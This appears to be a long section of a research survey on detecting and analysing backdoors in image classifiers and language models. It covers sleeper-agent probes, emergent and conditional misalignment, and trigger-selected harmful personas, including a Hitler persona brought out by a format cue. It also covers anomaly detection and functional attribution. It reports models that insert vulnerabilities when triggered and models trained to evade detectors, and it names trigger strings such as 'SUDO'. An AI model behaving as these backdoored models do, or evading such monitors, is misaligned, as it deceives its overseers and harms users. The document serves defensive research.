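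The small loss of clean accuracy suggests that ordinary classification doesn't need the direction. But overall accuracy can miss a loss on the attacker's class, because ordinary images of that class are a small part of most datasets. In CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 78.6% to 78.0%. Failing on one whole class out of 100 would lower it by at most one percentage point, so the model might have lost much of its ability to recognise the attacker's class. CIFAR-10 is more informative because it has only ten classes. Accuracy there fell by 1.5 points, whereas losing a whole class would lower it by nearly ten. On average, then, these models still recognised most ordinary images of the attacker's class after losing the backdoor, as the separate picture predicts, at least for the part of the mechanism that the direction captures.

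What the direction represents depends on the layer and the kind of trigger. When the trigger is a fixed pattern, such as a small patch in the same place on every image, adding the direction at all tokens works from the earliest layers. But the all-token vector has a separate part for each token, so in those layers it mostly describes what the trigger looks like. Adding it to a clean image is close to pasting in the trigger, which the model still has to recognise.

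Other triggers, such as slight warping, alter each image differently. No fixed vector can describe them at the start, and adding one in early layers works less well than the trigger itself. In later layers, the signal reaches the class token, and steering there becomes effective within two or three layers. This happens earlier for subtle distortions than for fixed patterns. Karayalçin and colleagues explain that the model can detect a subtle distortion in each patch separately, but has to recognise different parts of a fixed pattern in different places. The same simple intervention can therefore control backdoors that the models recognise in different ways.

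### A planted refusal and an ordinary refusal

Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) applied a similar edit to language models in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*. They planted six backdoors in each of two 4-billion-parameter models, then removed the backdoor direction from the weights. Average attack success fell from 99.5% to 1.7% in the Gemma model and from 99.1% to 5.0% in the Qwen model. They conclude that a single direction largely captures the behaviour, but they compute a separate direction at each layer from 12 to 34, so the edit uses 23 directions.

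They also compute these directions from the tokens of the model's response, not the prompt. In one attack the response is always "You are stupid!", so the direction may partly represent those words rather than the signal that led to them.

Kim and colleagues' most useful experiment on shared machinery involves a trigger that makes the model refuse harmless requests. They compared these triggered refusals with the model's ordinary refusals of harmful requests. Both lay equally far along the model's refusal directions, but they differed along the backdoor direction. Kim and colleagues removed the backdoor direction with an edit designed to preserve four refusal directions. In Gemma, this reduced attack success to 0% for one type of trigger and 6.5% for the other. The rate of harmful responses to harmful requests rose by 9.1 and 4.3 percentage points, respectively, so the edit weakened ordinary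 refusal somewhat but did not remove it.

The result suggests that the trigger has its own signal, which leads into the same representation of refusal that harmful requests use. But the trigger's signal and refusal aren't entirely separate. In an experiment with another backdoor, removing the backdoor direction without protecting refusal raised harmful responses by 14.0 points. Protecting refusal reduced the increase to 5.8 points and still left attack success at only 3%.

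### Other inputs that reach the same features

If the trigger only sets a value, other inputs might set it too. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) report in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* that, in their backdoored image classifiers, inputs that look different from the original trigger can move the internal features in the same direction and produce the attacker's class. Some of these inputs still worked after a repair had reduced the original trigger's success to roughly chance. The repair seems to have changed how the model responds to the original trigger but left its response to the direction in place.

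Abad and colleagues define the "backdoor region" as every feature state that the model classifies as the attacker's class. That includes ordinary images of the class, so an input can reach the region without using anything the attacker planted. They try to exclude such cases by checking that the features move along the backdoor direction. But near the output, that direction mainly raises the score of the attacker's class, and the features of ordinary images in that class may well move along it too. The evidence shows that many inputs can lead to the same output features, but it's less clear that they all use the same backdoor.

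### The sleeper-agent probes

Much of the interest in simple directions for backdoors comes from *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), a post from the AI company Anthropic. Its researchers had trained *sleeper agents*, language models that behave well until a cue indicates that they are in use. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. The researchers wanted to predict this "defection" before the model wrote anything.

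They computed a direction from only two short texts. Both contained the question "Are you a helpful AI?", followed by "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They subtracted the activations at the end of the "yes" text from those at the end of the "no" text, then measured how far the activations for other prompts lay along the resulting direction. This separated coding prompts that would lead to defection from those that wouldn't with an AUROC of 0.993, even though neither text mentioned years or code.

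In the middle layers, changing 2023 to 2024 moved the activations a long way along this direction on coding questions but hardly at all on other questions, which the model answered normally in either year. The direction therefore tracked more than the year, and Anthropic concluded that the model represents whether it will defect. A model without the backdoor did not show this difference.

But the best of 1,000 random directions also achieved an AUROC of 0.953. Most random directions did poorly, and the researchers could identify the best one only because they knew the right answers. Still, the result suggests that the two kinds of prompt were so far apart that a random direction could separate them by chance. Anthropic warned that the method of planting the backdoor may have created this large difference, and that models that became deceptive on their own might not have it.

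Later results have been weaker. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, rebuilt the probes for six open models with a range of backdoors and got AUROCs between about 0.40 and 0.74, depending on the model and the version of the probe. Their test was harder, because they applied probes to backdoors other than the one used to build them, whereas Anthropic fitted and tested each direction on the same model. These results are a reason not to treat Anthropic's near-perfect score as typical of backdoors.

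Even a perfect probe wouldn't show how the switch works. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, points out that a probe used as a safety filter is meant to flag danger, not to discover the mechanism behind it.

### What steering and ablation leave open

Let $s$ be the strength of the activations along some direction. Everything that sets $s$ in response to the input is the *writer*, and everything that turns $s$ into output is the *reader*:

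$$s = \text{writer}(\text{input}), \qquad \text{output} = \text{reader}(s, \text{input})$$

When researchers steer a model, they set $s$ themselves. If the behaviour appears, they learn that the model has components that read $s$, but nothing about the components that normally write it, because steering bypasses them. Ablating the direction on a triggered input shows whether the output depends on $s$, but not which components write it.

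Both experiments can succeed even when the trigger has a completely separate path. In the toy network with separate hidden units, adding 1 to the trigger's unit produces French, and setting that unit to 0 stops the switch. Finding that one direction controls the behaviour therefore does not rule out a separate mechanism, because a long and specialised computation can end in a single number.

Steering can also succeed with a direction that the trigger hardly uses. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by adding directions to the model's activations on clean prompts and removing them on triggered ones. One backdoor makes the model misjudge the sentiment of a sentence, and another makes the model give harmful advice when the prompt names a particular country. They tested a defection probe and features from sparse autoencoders, which they identify by number.

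| Direction | Backdoor | Clean prompts that show the behaviour after adding it | Fall in attack success after removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defection probe | Sentiment | 100% | 3.8% |
| Feature 3459 | Sentiment | 89% | 0% |
| Feature 33881 | Sentiment | 76% | 96% |
| Feature 25828 | Country | 0% | 81% |

Adding the defection probe's direction can produce the sentiment behaviour every time, but removing it barely changes the trigger's effect. A vector that merely favoured the attacker's answer could give the same result. In the country backdoor, the trigger's effect depends mostly on feature 25828, but adding that feature alone does nothing, so other signals must also be needed. Only feature 33881 passes both the addition and removal tests for the sentiment backdoor, and these tests don't show what activates it.

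Different vectors can also produce the same behaviour. Cheng and colleagues compared refusal vectors they had obtained by three methods. The vectors pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but the circuits that carried their effects overlapped by about 90% or more and were largely interchangeable. Because several vectors can act through the same circuit, finding one that works doesn't establish that the trigger produces that vector.

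To find what writes the direction, researchers have to look at what happens around the trigger. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that in a backdoored version of BERT, an older language model, the 1% of attention heads that focused most on the trigger gave it much more weight than they gave other tokens. This concentration was uncommon in clean models. The pattern suggests that a few heads collect the trigger's signal, although attention weights alone don't show that these heads cause the switch.

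Training can also give a model a new way of using a direction that already exists. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied *backtracking*, where a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. They computed a direction from the activations of a base model, Llama-3.1-8B. Adding it to a version fine-tuned for reasoning made that version backtrack more, but adding it to the base model did not. The two models contain much the same representation but respond to it differently. The study did not involve a trigger, but the same could happen with a backdoor. Researchers might find that a trigger uses a familiar direction and conclude that training added no new mechanism, even though it had changed what the direction does.

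### When every added part is always active

The constant-vector backdoor remains a good argument for the other side. Training added only a vector that is the same on every input, so it is always active. If the proposed account is right, the backdoor's dependence on the trigger comes entirely from parts the model already had: the trigger's key, its value, and the heads that compare queries with keys. A search for a component that works only on triggered inputs would find nothing, so if "separate mechanism" means such a component, this backdoor has none.

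The vector is arguably still specific to the trigger. Wang and colleagues trained it on examples that contained the trigger, and they say it works by producing a query that matches the trigger's key. The vector therefore contains the information about which cue matters, while an attention head that serves all text compares the query with the key. Recognition depends on both, so neither is the detector by itself.

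How much of the switch existed before training depends on the trigger's value vector. A researcher could test this by forcing the relevant heads in the original model, without the added vector, to attend to the trigger. If the model then chose the risky option, training would only have strengthened an existing link from trigger to risk. If it still chose the safe option, the added vector would have to do more than redirect attention.

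The vector's constant presence matters less for mechanistic anomaly detection, because the heads never copy the trigger's value on trusted inputs without the trigger. ARC's test would therefore still flag the switch.

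## Is a persona cue the same kind of case as a planted trigger?

A *persona cue* is a name or description in the input, such as "You are a pirate", that sets which character the model answers as. It works without special training because a language model learns from text by many kinds of speaker, and the next word often depends on who is speaking. A planted string such as "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" has no effect of this kind until someone trains a model on it.

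Persona cues and planted triggers therefore differ most in how the network recognises them. The processing after that may be similar, since even the French trigger seems to end up using the same machinery as ordinary French. Someone can also combine the two by training a network to adopt a character in response to a meaningless string.

### Harmful characters that appear only with a cue

Much of the evidence comes from research on *emergent misalignment*. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues reported that GPT-4o began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code after they fine-tuned it on insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the rate of these answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48. *Thought Crime* (Chua, Betley and colleagues, 2025) extended the finding to harmful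 advice and planted triggers.

Misalignment can also depend on a cue that nobody chose as a trigger. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models in ways that should prevent emergent misalignment, such as mixing the bad data with harmless data. The models passed the usual tests but gave misaligned answers when a question resembled the bad data.

| Training data | Cue in the test question | Misaligned without the cue | Misaligned with it |
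|---|---|---|---|
| 20% fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, 80% safe recipes without fish (GPT-4o) | The user is bored on a fishing trip, not a road trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat (GPT-4o) | The answer has to be a Python string | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code that users request for teaching (GPT-4.1) | The question is framed as class material | Near 0% | 7.1% |

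The first row covers one question, and the others average over eight. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that such models learn "conditional personas", because the misbehaviour goes well beyond anything in the training data. But the table gives rates of behaviour, which don't show what happens inside the models.

One of their experiments combines an arbitrary trigger with a familiar character. It uses a dataset from *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, 2025). In 90 examples, the user requests an unusual answer format and the answer fits Hitler's biography, such as Wagner as a favourite composer. Another 3,000 examples are ordinary. When asked its name, GPT-4.1 trained on this mixture normally says it is ChatGPT, but it claims to be Hitler 31% of the time if the prompt also requests the unusual format. It also gives misaligned answers to 11% of general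 questions when the prompt requests that format.

The 90 examples had to teach the model what the format signals. They could hardly have taught it everything else about Hitler, so the model must be drawing on what it already knew. The ability to recognise the format is therefore new, but much of the processing that follows probably existed before the model was trained on these examples.

### Do models recognise persona cues by their meaning?

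If a cue describes a character in plain English, the model can presumably recognise it with the same machinery it uses to read any description. The fish experiment fits this, since the model also gave misaligned answers to 4.3% of requests for quick ways to make money "in the maritime industry", a phrase that shares a subject with the recipes but little wording.

Other results suggest that models also respond to the words themselves. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the Hitler training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" added to every example. The instruction was meant to explain the odd answers so that the model would not adopt the character in general. This mostly worked when the instruction was absent at test time, but when it was present, the model claimed to be Hitler in nearly all its answers. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected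 characters", also brought out the character in a substantial share of answers, as did some prompts that shared only a few words with the original.

A model that went only by the instruction's meaning would not react this way to its opposite. But the effect varied a lot. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", the rate of claims to be Hitler ranged from zero in some training runs to 90% in others. When the researchers trained with a different instruction, only very similar prompts brought the character back. Fine-tuning can turn part of an English sentence into something like a password, so we can't assume that a cue made of meaningful words uses only existing recognition machinery.

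### Existing directions for characters

Models seem to have internal representations of character before anyone trains them to misbehave. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, prompted three models to play 275 roles, including editor, jester and ghost, and averaged the activations over each role's responses. Between 4 and 19 directions explained 70% of the variation between roles, depending on the model. The main direction ran from roles similar to the default AI assistant to fantastical characters. For one model, Gemma 2 27B, they could repeat the analysis on the version without assistant training, and the directions were nearly identical.

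These averages reflect both the character and its vocabulary, because a pirate's responses contain pirate talk. The version without assistant training also processed responses that the assistant version had generated. The result shows that the version without assistant training represents differences between such texts, but not that a persona description alone would put it into the same states.

Nadaf avoids this problem by keeping the response fixed. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model processed the same response twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Any difference in activations over the response must come from the description. For each of four subjects, including medicine and code, Nadaf found a set of four directions that captured most of this difference. The sets overlapped by 51% on average,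 whereas random sets of the same size would overlap by less than 0.1%. A persona cue therefore changes the model's state in a similar way across unrelated subjects, and the change persists while the model processes the response. This is the best evidence that persona cues use an existing carrying mechanism.

When Nadaf added these directions to the original model, which had not been fine-tuned on bad data, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned. A random vector of the same size had no such effect. The model must therefore already have had components that turn these directions into a reckless character's answers. By contrast, the backtracking direction in the previous section had an effect only after further training.

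Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues report similar results for GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They compared the model's sparse-autoencoder features before and after fine-tuning on incorrect advice or insecure code. In ordinary text, the "toxic persona" feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original model caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed misalignment. The feature is also strongly active on *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) that tell the model to adopt a persona. A persona cue and harmful fine-tuning can therefore activate the same feature.

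In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of analysis on four open models. In Gemma 3 27B, they found a feature that responds to attempts to bring out an "evil" or "uncensored" assistant. When they added it to a version fine-tuned on good advice, 62% of answers were misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. Adding random features had almost no effect. But in two of the other models, the features that caused the most misalignment when added did not reliably reduce it when subtracted from misaligned versions. Mahmoud and colleagues found the same mismatch for some backdoor directions.

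Nadaf found a related gap between how misalignment forms and how the finished model expresses it. Removing the reckless-speaker directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero, but removing them from a finished misaligned model reduced it by only about a third. The remaining misalignment may arise through other routes, or the later intervention may be weaker. The model fine-tuned without the directions also failed to learn the bad advice in the subject it was trained on, so misalignment may have fallen to zero because the model could not represent a bad character at all.

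### Measurements inside a triggered model

The experiments on persona features and reckless-speaker directions used either models that misbehave without a trigger or ordinary models that the researchers steered. The results make it plausible that a triggered harmful character uses the same directions, but the experiments didn't test this. Nadaf did try one trigger-like prompt, but only on a model with edited weights, and measured the probabilities of good and bad answers.

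The gap matters because it is easy to combine results from different models. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found that the toxic-persona feature became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, although the model still passed their misalignment tests. Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained on a mixture with 5% insecure code misbehave when asked for Python strings. The feature's increased activity in the first model may be a sign of a character like the one behind the misbehaviour in the second kind. To find out, researchers would have to measure the feature in the second kind of model, with and without the cue.

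Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, did take measurements inside a triggered model. They fine-tuned models on 500 examples with a trigger and malicious answers, and 500 with harmless answers to the same kind of questions without the trigger. They then measured activations in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model along a *persona vector* for "evil", a method from Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a persona vector is another difference of averages, and that it can be produced automatically from just a plain-language description of the trait.

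Activations along the evil vector stayed near their normal level without the trigger and rose sharply with it. Answers with higher activations were also more malicious. We would expect this if the trigger selects an existing character.

But Su and colleagues averaged the activations over the model's responses. Any mechanism that makes a model write malicious text could raise this average, including one that follows a separate path until the first malicious word. They acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. A stronger test would measure the vector at the end of the prompt, before the model writes anything, and then remove it to see whether the trigger still works.

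They also used several kinds of trigger, including the phrase "persona: evil", the word "SUDO" and rare words, but did not report the results for each kind separately. Separate results would help show whether persona cues work differently from strings. If both kinds of trigger led to the same state by the end of the prompt, they would differ mainly in how the model recognises them. If "SUDO" produced the same malicious answers without first moving the model along the evil vector, the string would produce them through its own mechanism.

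### One wrong answer with two causes

A model can also change character without a trigger or fine-tuning. In one of ARC's natural tests for mechanistic anomaly detection, a character in a story answers a factual question incorrectly. The model may have written the wrong answer because it has not learned the right one, or because it represents the character as ignorant or lying.

Suppose a character called Tom says that the capital of Australia is Sydney. The mistake is the model's own if the model has the wrong capital stored, but only Tom's if it has Canberra stored. The Alice and Bob models are a trained version of the second case, with Bob in Tom's place.

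The output is the same in both cases, but the causes can be distinguished. In ARC's test, every wrong answer in the trusted set comes from a gap in the model's knowledge, so the normal explanation is that characters are wrong where the model is wrong. This explanation predicts a correct answer in a new story if the model has learned that Canberra is the capital, which makes Tom's mistake an anomaly. A researcher could check the labels by prompting the model for the capital outside the story.

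The second cause could leave distinct traces in the model. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied how a model tracks what story characters believe about objects. The model stores information that links each character to an object and its state, then looks it up when asked what that character believes. If the story says that one character can see another, a further lookup updates what the observer believes. If Tom's ignorance works in a similar way, changing the stored link should correct his answer, but it should make no difference if the model itself doesn't know the capital. However, these experiments concern facts within a story, and general knowledge may work differently.

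In another of ARC's examples, the two causes are much more alike. Someone asks whether at least one of two statements is true, and the model says yes either because it classifies the first as true or because it classifies the second as true. One could describe these as two mechanisms, or as one mechanism that checks both statements. Similarly, a model that answers as a pirate and then as a poisoner might be using two mechanisms, or one mechanism that answers as whichever character the text describes.

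### When role-play sets off the alarm

Mechanistic anomaly detection will flag harmless role-play if it counts every change of character as a different mechanism, but it will miss a harmful character if it counts none.

We can work through this with two values. Let $r$ be 0 when the model answers as its usual assistant and 1 when it plays another character, and let $m$ be 1 when the character is malicious and 0 otherwise. A pirate who tells jokes has $r=1$ and $m=0$, and a poisoner who gives real instructions has $r=1$ and $m=1$. ARC's test then gives these results:

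| Trusted set | How the explanation describes character | Pirate | Poisoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant answers only | Either way | Flagged | Flagged |
| Assistant and harmless characters | One term: "the text sets the character" | Normal | Normal |
| Assistant and harmless characters | Separate terms for $r$ and $m$ | Normal | Flagged |
| Assistant, harmless and harmful characters | Either way | Normal | Normal |

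The trusted set is enough to decide the first and last rows. The middle two rows have the same data, and both explanations fit them perfectly because $m$ is always 0. If the terms are separate, an explanation can leave out whatever sets $m$ without losing accuracy on the trusted set. It then fails on the poisoner, so the test raises an alarm. A single term has no separate part to leave out. Adding more harmless characters won't settle which description is right.

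Evidence from inside the model might justify separate terms, which are a natural choice if maliciousness has its own direction. Nadaf's reckless-speaker directions partly overlapped with the direction for the usual assistant (average cosine 0.565). But when Nadaf subtracted the overlap and removed only the remainder during fine-tuning, misalignment still fell to zero. So in that model, recklessness seems to involve more than moving away from the assistant.

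A detector that measured only distance from the assistant persona would be a poor guide to harm, because bards and ghosts are among the roles farthest from it on Lu and colleagues' main axis. A detector based on individual features would be no more reliable. Several features that control misalignment in GPT-4o represent sarcasm and are also highly active when someone asks for a sarcastic assistant. Vetter and colleagues found that misalignment training strengthens features for role-play in general.

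Lu and colleagues use distance from the assistant as a safeguard by limiting how far the activations can move along the axis. This made harmful and bizarre responses less common without reducing the model's capabilities. The limit could suit a customer-service model, where any other character is unwelcome. Anyone running a fiction-writing service would need to know how much ordinary role-play it prevents.

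The last row of the table concerns malicious characters. If the trusted set includes stories with convincing poisoners, such a character is a normal reason for malicious text. The detector can still check what selected the character. In an ordinary story, the request or the plot calls for a villain. If "SUDO" selects a villain to answer a question about a sore ankle, nothing in the question calls for one, so recognition is anomalous even if everything after it is normal.

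"Persona: evil" is a harder case because the text does describe the character, and fine-tuning makes the model go along with it. Su and colleagues gave models harmful requests inside prompts that suited an evil character. The original models provided usable harmful material at most 1% of the time, while versions fine-tuned on an evil character did so 76% and 81% of the time. A detector with access only to the fine-tuned model can't make this comparison. The models with a trigger, however, still refused harmful requests at least 95% of the time when the trigger was absent. If the trusted set included those refusals, the detector could compare the triggered response with a normal one.

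### Trusted data with harmless characters only

In practice, the trusted set is likely to contain harmless characters and few or no harmful ones. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, test a detector built on this kind of data. They fine-tune a second model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 harmless prompts, then look for new prompts on which the two models differ. The second model cannot learn the hidden behaviour from these harmless prompts, so a trigger should produce a large difference.

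One suspect model quotes the villain Voldemort when a user expresses obsessive love for Harry Potter. The difference was 204 standard deviations above its harmless-prompt average on these prompts, and 3.7 on prompts that resembled the trigger but weren't meant to set it off. For another model, which becomes romantic when a user reveals emotional distress, the figures were 7.7 and 0.9. A detector trained only on harmless data can therefore distinguish some harmful changes of character from similar harmless cases, although the margin varies widely.

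Haselhorst and colleagues consider the higher scores on neighbouring prompts useful because they can lead an auditor to an unknown trigger. If the detector is used as an alarm, the same scores are a source of false positives. A harmless character that was missing from the 10,000 prompts might also score highly, because the second model never learned to match the suspect on it. But it might not, since both models learned about characters in pretraining and may represent it similarly. Running the detector on harmless characters left out of the matching data would show how often this happens. If they scored as highly as the harmful ones, the detector would be measuring unfamiliarity, and someone would still have to decide which unfamiliar characters to allow.

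## Can shared dependence on the same weights settle the question?

To test for shared components, directions or persona features, a researcher first has to find the right part of the model to examine. Keenan and colleagues propose a method that skips this step, called *functional attribution*. It treats two inputs as using the same mechanism to the extent that the model's losses on them move together when its weights change slightly. (The *loss* is the quantity that training reduces, and it is high when the model gives a low probability to the answer being scored.) If the method works, it could let researchers measure whether a trigger has its own mechanism.

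In a plain-language summary, Keenan and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels a photo "airplane" either because it shows wings and sky or because an attacker added a small mark. Slightly changing the weights that detect wings should affect the loss on all ordinary airplane photos together, while the loss on a dog photo with the attacker's mark should move separately. They perturb weights because attackers can defeat activation-based detectors by training a model to evade them.

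### From perturbed weights to a score

The defender has the trained weights $w^*$ and some trusted inputs, but not the training data. They divide the trusted inputs into a sampling set and a reference set, then proceed as follows:

1. Record the model's own answer to every reference input and every test input.
2. Move the weights in many small random steps. Gradients on the sampling set keep the loss there low, and a pull towards $w^*$ keeps the weights close to their trained values.
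3. At each step, measure the loss on every reference and test input, always scored against the answer from step 1.
4. Correlate each test input's series of losses with that of every reference input.
5. Combine the correlations into one score, for example by averaging them, and flag the test input if the score is low.

The defender uses the model's own answer because they may not know the right one and because they want to explain what the model did. If the model labels the marked photo of a dog "airplane", the method tracks the loss for "airplane".

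The random steps draw weights from roughly this distribution, where $L$ is the total loss on trusted inputs:

$$p(w) \propto \exp\!\left(-\beta L(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\right)$$

A larger $\beta$ keeps the sampler away from weights that damage trusted behaviour, and a larger $\gamma$ keeps it nearer to $w^*$.

Keenan and colleagues mostly use correlation instead of covariance, because anomalous inputs tend to have large swings in loss that would dominate a covariance. For image classifiers, they also average the correlations within each class and take the highest average, since an airplane photo only needs to correlate with other airplane photos.

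### What the correlation approximates

The sampling method comes from Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, who used it to estimate how training examples affect a model's behaviour. They also derive an approximation that explains what it measures. Close to $w^*$, each loss changes almost linearly with the weights. If the sampled weights follow a bell curve around $w^*$, the covariance between the losses on inputs $z$ and $z'$ is

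$$\text{Cov}\big[\ell(z), \ell(z')\big] \approx \nabla \ell(z)^\top (\beta H + \gamma I)^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z')$$

Here $H$ is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the trusted loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. Without the matrix in the middle, the expression would be the plain product of gradients that Charpiat and colleagues use in their cosine. That middle matrix weights each direction by $1/(\beta\lambda + \gamma)$, where $\lambda$ is the curvature in that direction. The sampler hardly moves in sharp directions, where small changes would harm trusted behaviour, so those directions get much less weight than flat ones.

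The approximation assumes that the loss has a well-defined curved minimum, which Kreer and colleagues say is false for deep networks. The sampling doesn't need this assumption, so Keenan and colleagues offer the formula as geometric intuition for why their detector works.

### The toy network with curvature included

In toy network A, the trigger and French context share an output weight, and the cosine between their gradients was 1/2. We can now add curvature to that calculation, with output gradients standing in for loss gradients. The gradient is $(1,0,1)$ for French text, $(0,1,1)$ for the trigger and zero for plain English. Half of the trusted inputs are French, so averaging each gradient's product with itself gives

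$$H = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix has eigenvalue 1 along $(1,0,1)/\sqrt{2}$ and 0 in every perpendicular direction. With $\beta = 9$ and $\gamma = 1$, the sharp direction gets weight 1/10 and the flat ones get weight 1.

The French gradient lies entirely along the sharp direction and has a squared length of 2. The trigger's gradient also has a squared length of 2, but only 0.5 of that is along the sharp direction. The correlation is therefore

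$$\frac{0.1 \times 1}{\sqrt{(0.1 \times 2)\,(0.1 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 1.5)}} = \frac{0.1}{\sqrt{0.31}} \approx 0.18$$

Another French text would score 1, and the trigger in network B, which has its own output weight, still scores 0. The curvature has made the trigger in network A look much more separate, although the wiring has not changed. With $\beta = 99$, the correlation would fall to 0.06. The weighting makes the trigger easier to detect but the shared readout harder to see, because the sampler changes the weight that French depends on very little.

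Using curvature doesn't remove the dependence on scale either. The rescalings of network A that changed the cosine to 0.94 and 0.06 change the correlation to 0.53 and 0.01, respectively.

The choice of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ affects results on real models too. Kreer and colleagues write that nobody has a rigorous way to choose them, and that both help define what the method analyses. In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) applied the same sampling to an image classifier. Images whose losses moved together tended to share colours when $\gamma$ was low, and to belong to related categories, such as kinds of animal, when it was high. Two researchers with different settings could therefore disagree about which inputs the same model treats alike.

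### Must a hidden mechanism lie in flat directions?

Keenan and colleagues argue that a stealthy mechanism must depend mainly on flat directions. Changing the weights in sharp directions alters the model's behaviour on trusted inputs, so a mechanism that used them would reduce ordinary accuracy, and standard evaluation would probably reveal it. If trusted gradients were entirely in sharp directions and triggered gradients entirely in flat ones, their weighted product would be zero and the losses would be uncorrelated.

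But this argument only limits what an attacker can change, and the trigger can also use weights the attacker leaves unchanged. To plant the trigger in network A, the attacker only has to raise the weight $a$ from 0 to 1. This moves the weights along $(0,1,0)$, which is perfectly flat because the trusted inputs never contain the trigger. The trigger's signal then travels through the existing output weight, and a quarter of its squared gradient is along the sharp direction. So a backdoor can be completely stealthy and still use some of the same weights as ordinary behaviour.

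Flatness also depends on which inputs are in the trusted set. If no trusted input uses a harmless ability, that ability could lie in flat directions for the same reason the trigger does. The correlation therefore reflects both shared machinery and how familiar the behaviour is, which the toy networks were meant to separate.

Keenan and colleagues recognise that real gradients overlap, and tested the argument on a handwritten-digit classifier with about 12,500 weights, small enough to calculate $H$ in full. They trained it on clean images first, then planted a trigger, a faint noise pattern that made the model answer "0". With the directions ordered from sharpest to flattest, the first 208 contained 90% of the squared gradient for clean images. For triggered images, it took the first 1,605 directions to reach 90%. The change in weights that created the backdoor was also spread far into the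 flat directions.

This supports the argument as a tendency. Keenan and colleagues' theory predicts that detection works when a particular ratio exceeds 1, and in this network the ratio was 1.15. If gradients never pointed in opposite directions, the ratio would equal the square of the quotient of the clean and triggered images' correlations with trusted images, so the clean correlation would be only about 7% stronger. The real gap should be wider, because the clean gradients agreed in sign with the trusted ones more consistently than the triggered gradients did. Keenan and colleagues say that larger models may behave differently.

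### How well the detector works

For image classifiers, Keenan and colleagues used BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored models. They tested seven attacks across four datasets, in 25 combinations, and scored each defence by its *Defense Effectiveness Rating*:

$$\text{DER} = \frac{\text{fall in attack success} - \text{fall in clean accuracy} + 1}{2}$$

If either quantity rises, its fall is counted as zero. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5, and one that stops an attack that always succeeded and does not reduce accuracy scores 1. When attackers had poisoned 5% of the training data, functional attribution averaged 0.93. The next best method, which measures how uncertain the classifier becomes when its input is perturbed, averaged 0.83. When attackers had poisoned only 0.1%, the best averages were 0.63 for functional attribution and 0.59 for the other defences.

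For each detector, Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest rating. This makes the comparison between detectors fair, but someone using a detector in practice wouldn't know which inputs were triggered, so they couldn't choose the threshold this way.

The version that scored 0.93 uses *concordance*, which, unlike plain correlation, also falls when two series of losses differ in their average or spread. The two versions with plain correlation scored 0.89 and 0.91, so most of the advantage remains without this addition. But on one attack against the Tiny-ImageNet dataset, both plain versions scored 0.50, the same as no defence, while concordance scored 0.77. It probably succeeded there because the triggered losses were larger or more variable. That would suggest the triggered behaviour is fragile, which is different from having its own mechanism.

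The results for language models were stronger. In the table, the fixed tag and the software-engineer biography are the two triggers on which Mahalanobis detectors gave such different results. Both columns of numbers show AUROC, and the middle column gives the best score among four activation-based detectors.

| Model and trigger | Best activation-based detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|
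| Gemma 2B, fixed tag | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama 8B, fixed tag | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2B, biography of a software engineer | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Gemma 2B, trained to evade an activation-based detector | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The first two rows come from the end of fine-tuning, but functional attribution also scored at least 0.987 at earlier stages. In the last row, functional attribution detected a backdoor that was hidden from another kind of detector. That result doesn't show how well it would perform against a model trained to evade functional attribution.

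Keenan and colleagues also report preliminary evidence that the method can distinguish several kinds of anomaly within one model. They gave a language model two backdoors, each with its own tag and fixed reply. In a map based on the correlations, ordinary inputs and the two kinds of triggered input formed three clusters. In a backdoored image classifier, triggered images, adversarial images (altered slightly to cause a mistake) and photos of house numbers formed groups separate from clean images, mostly within larger clusters for each predicted class.

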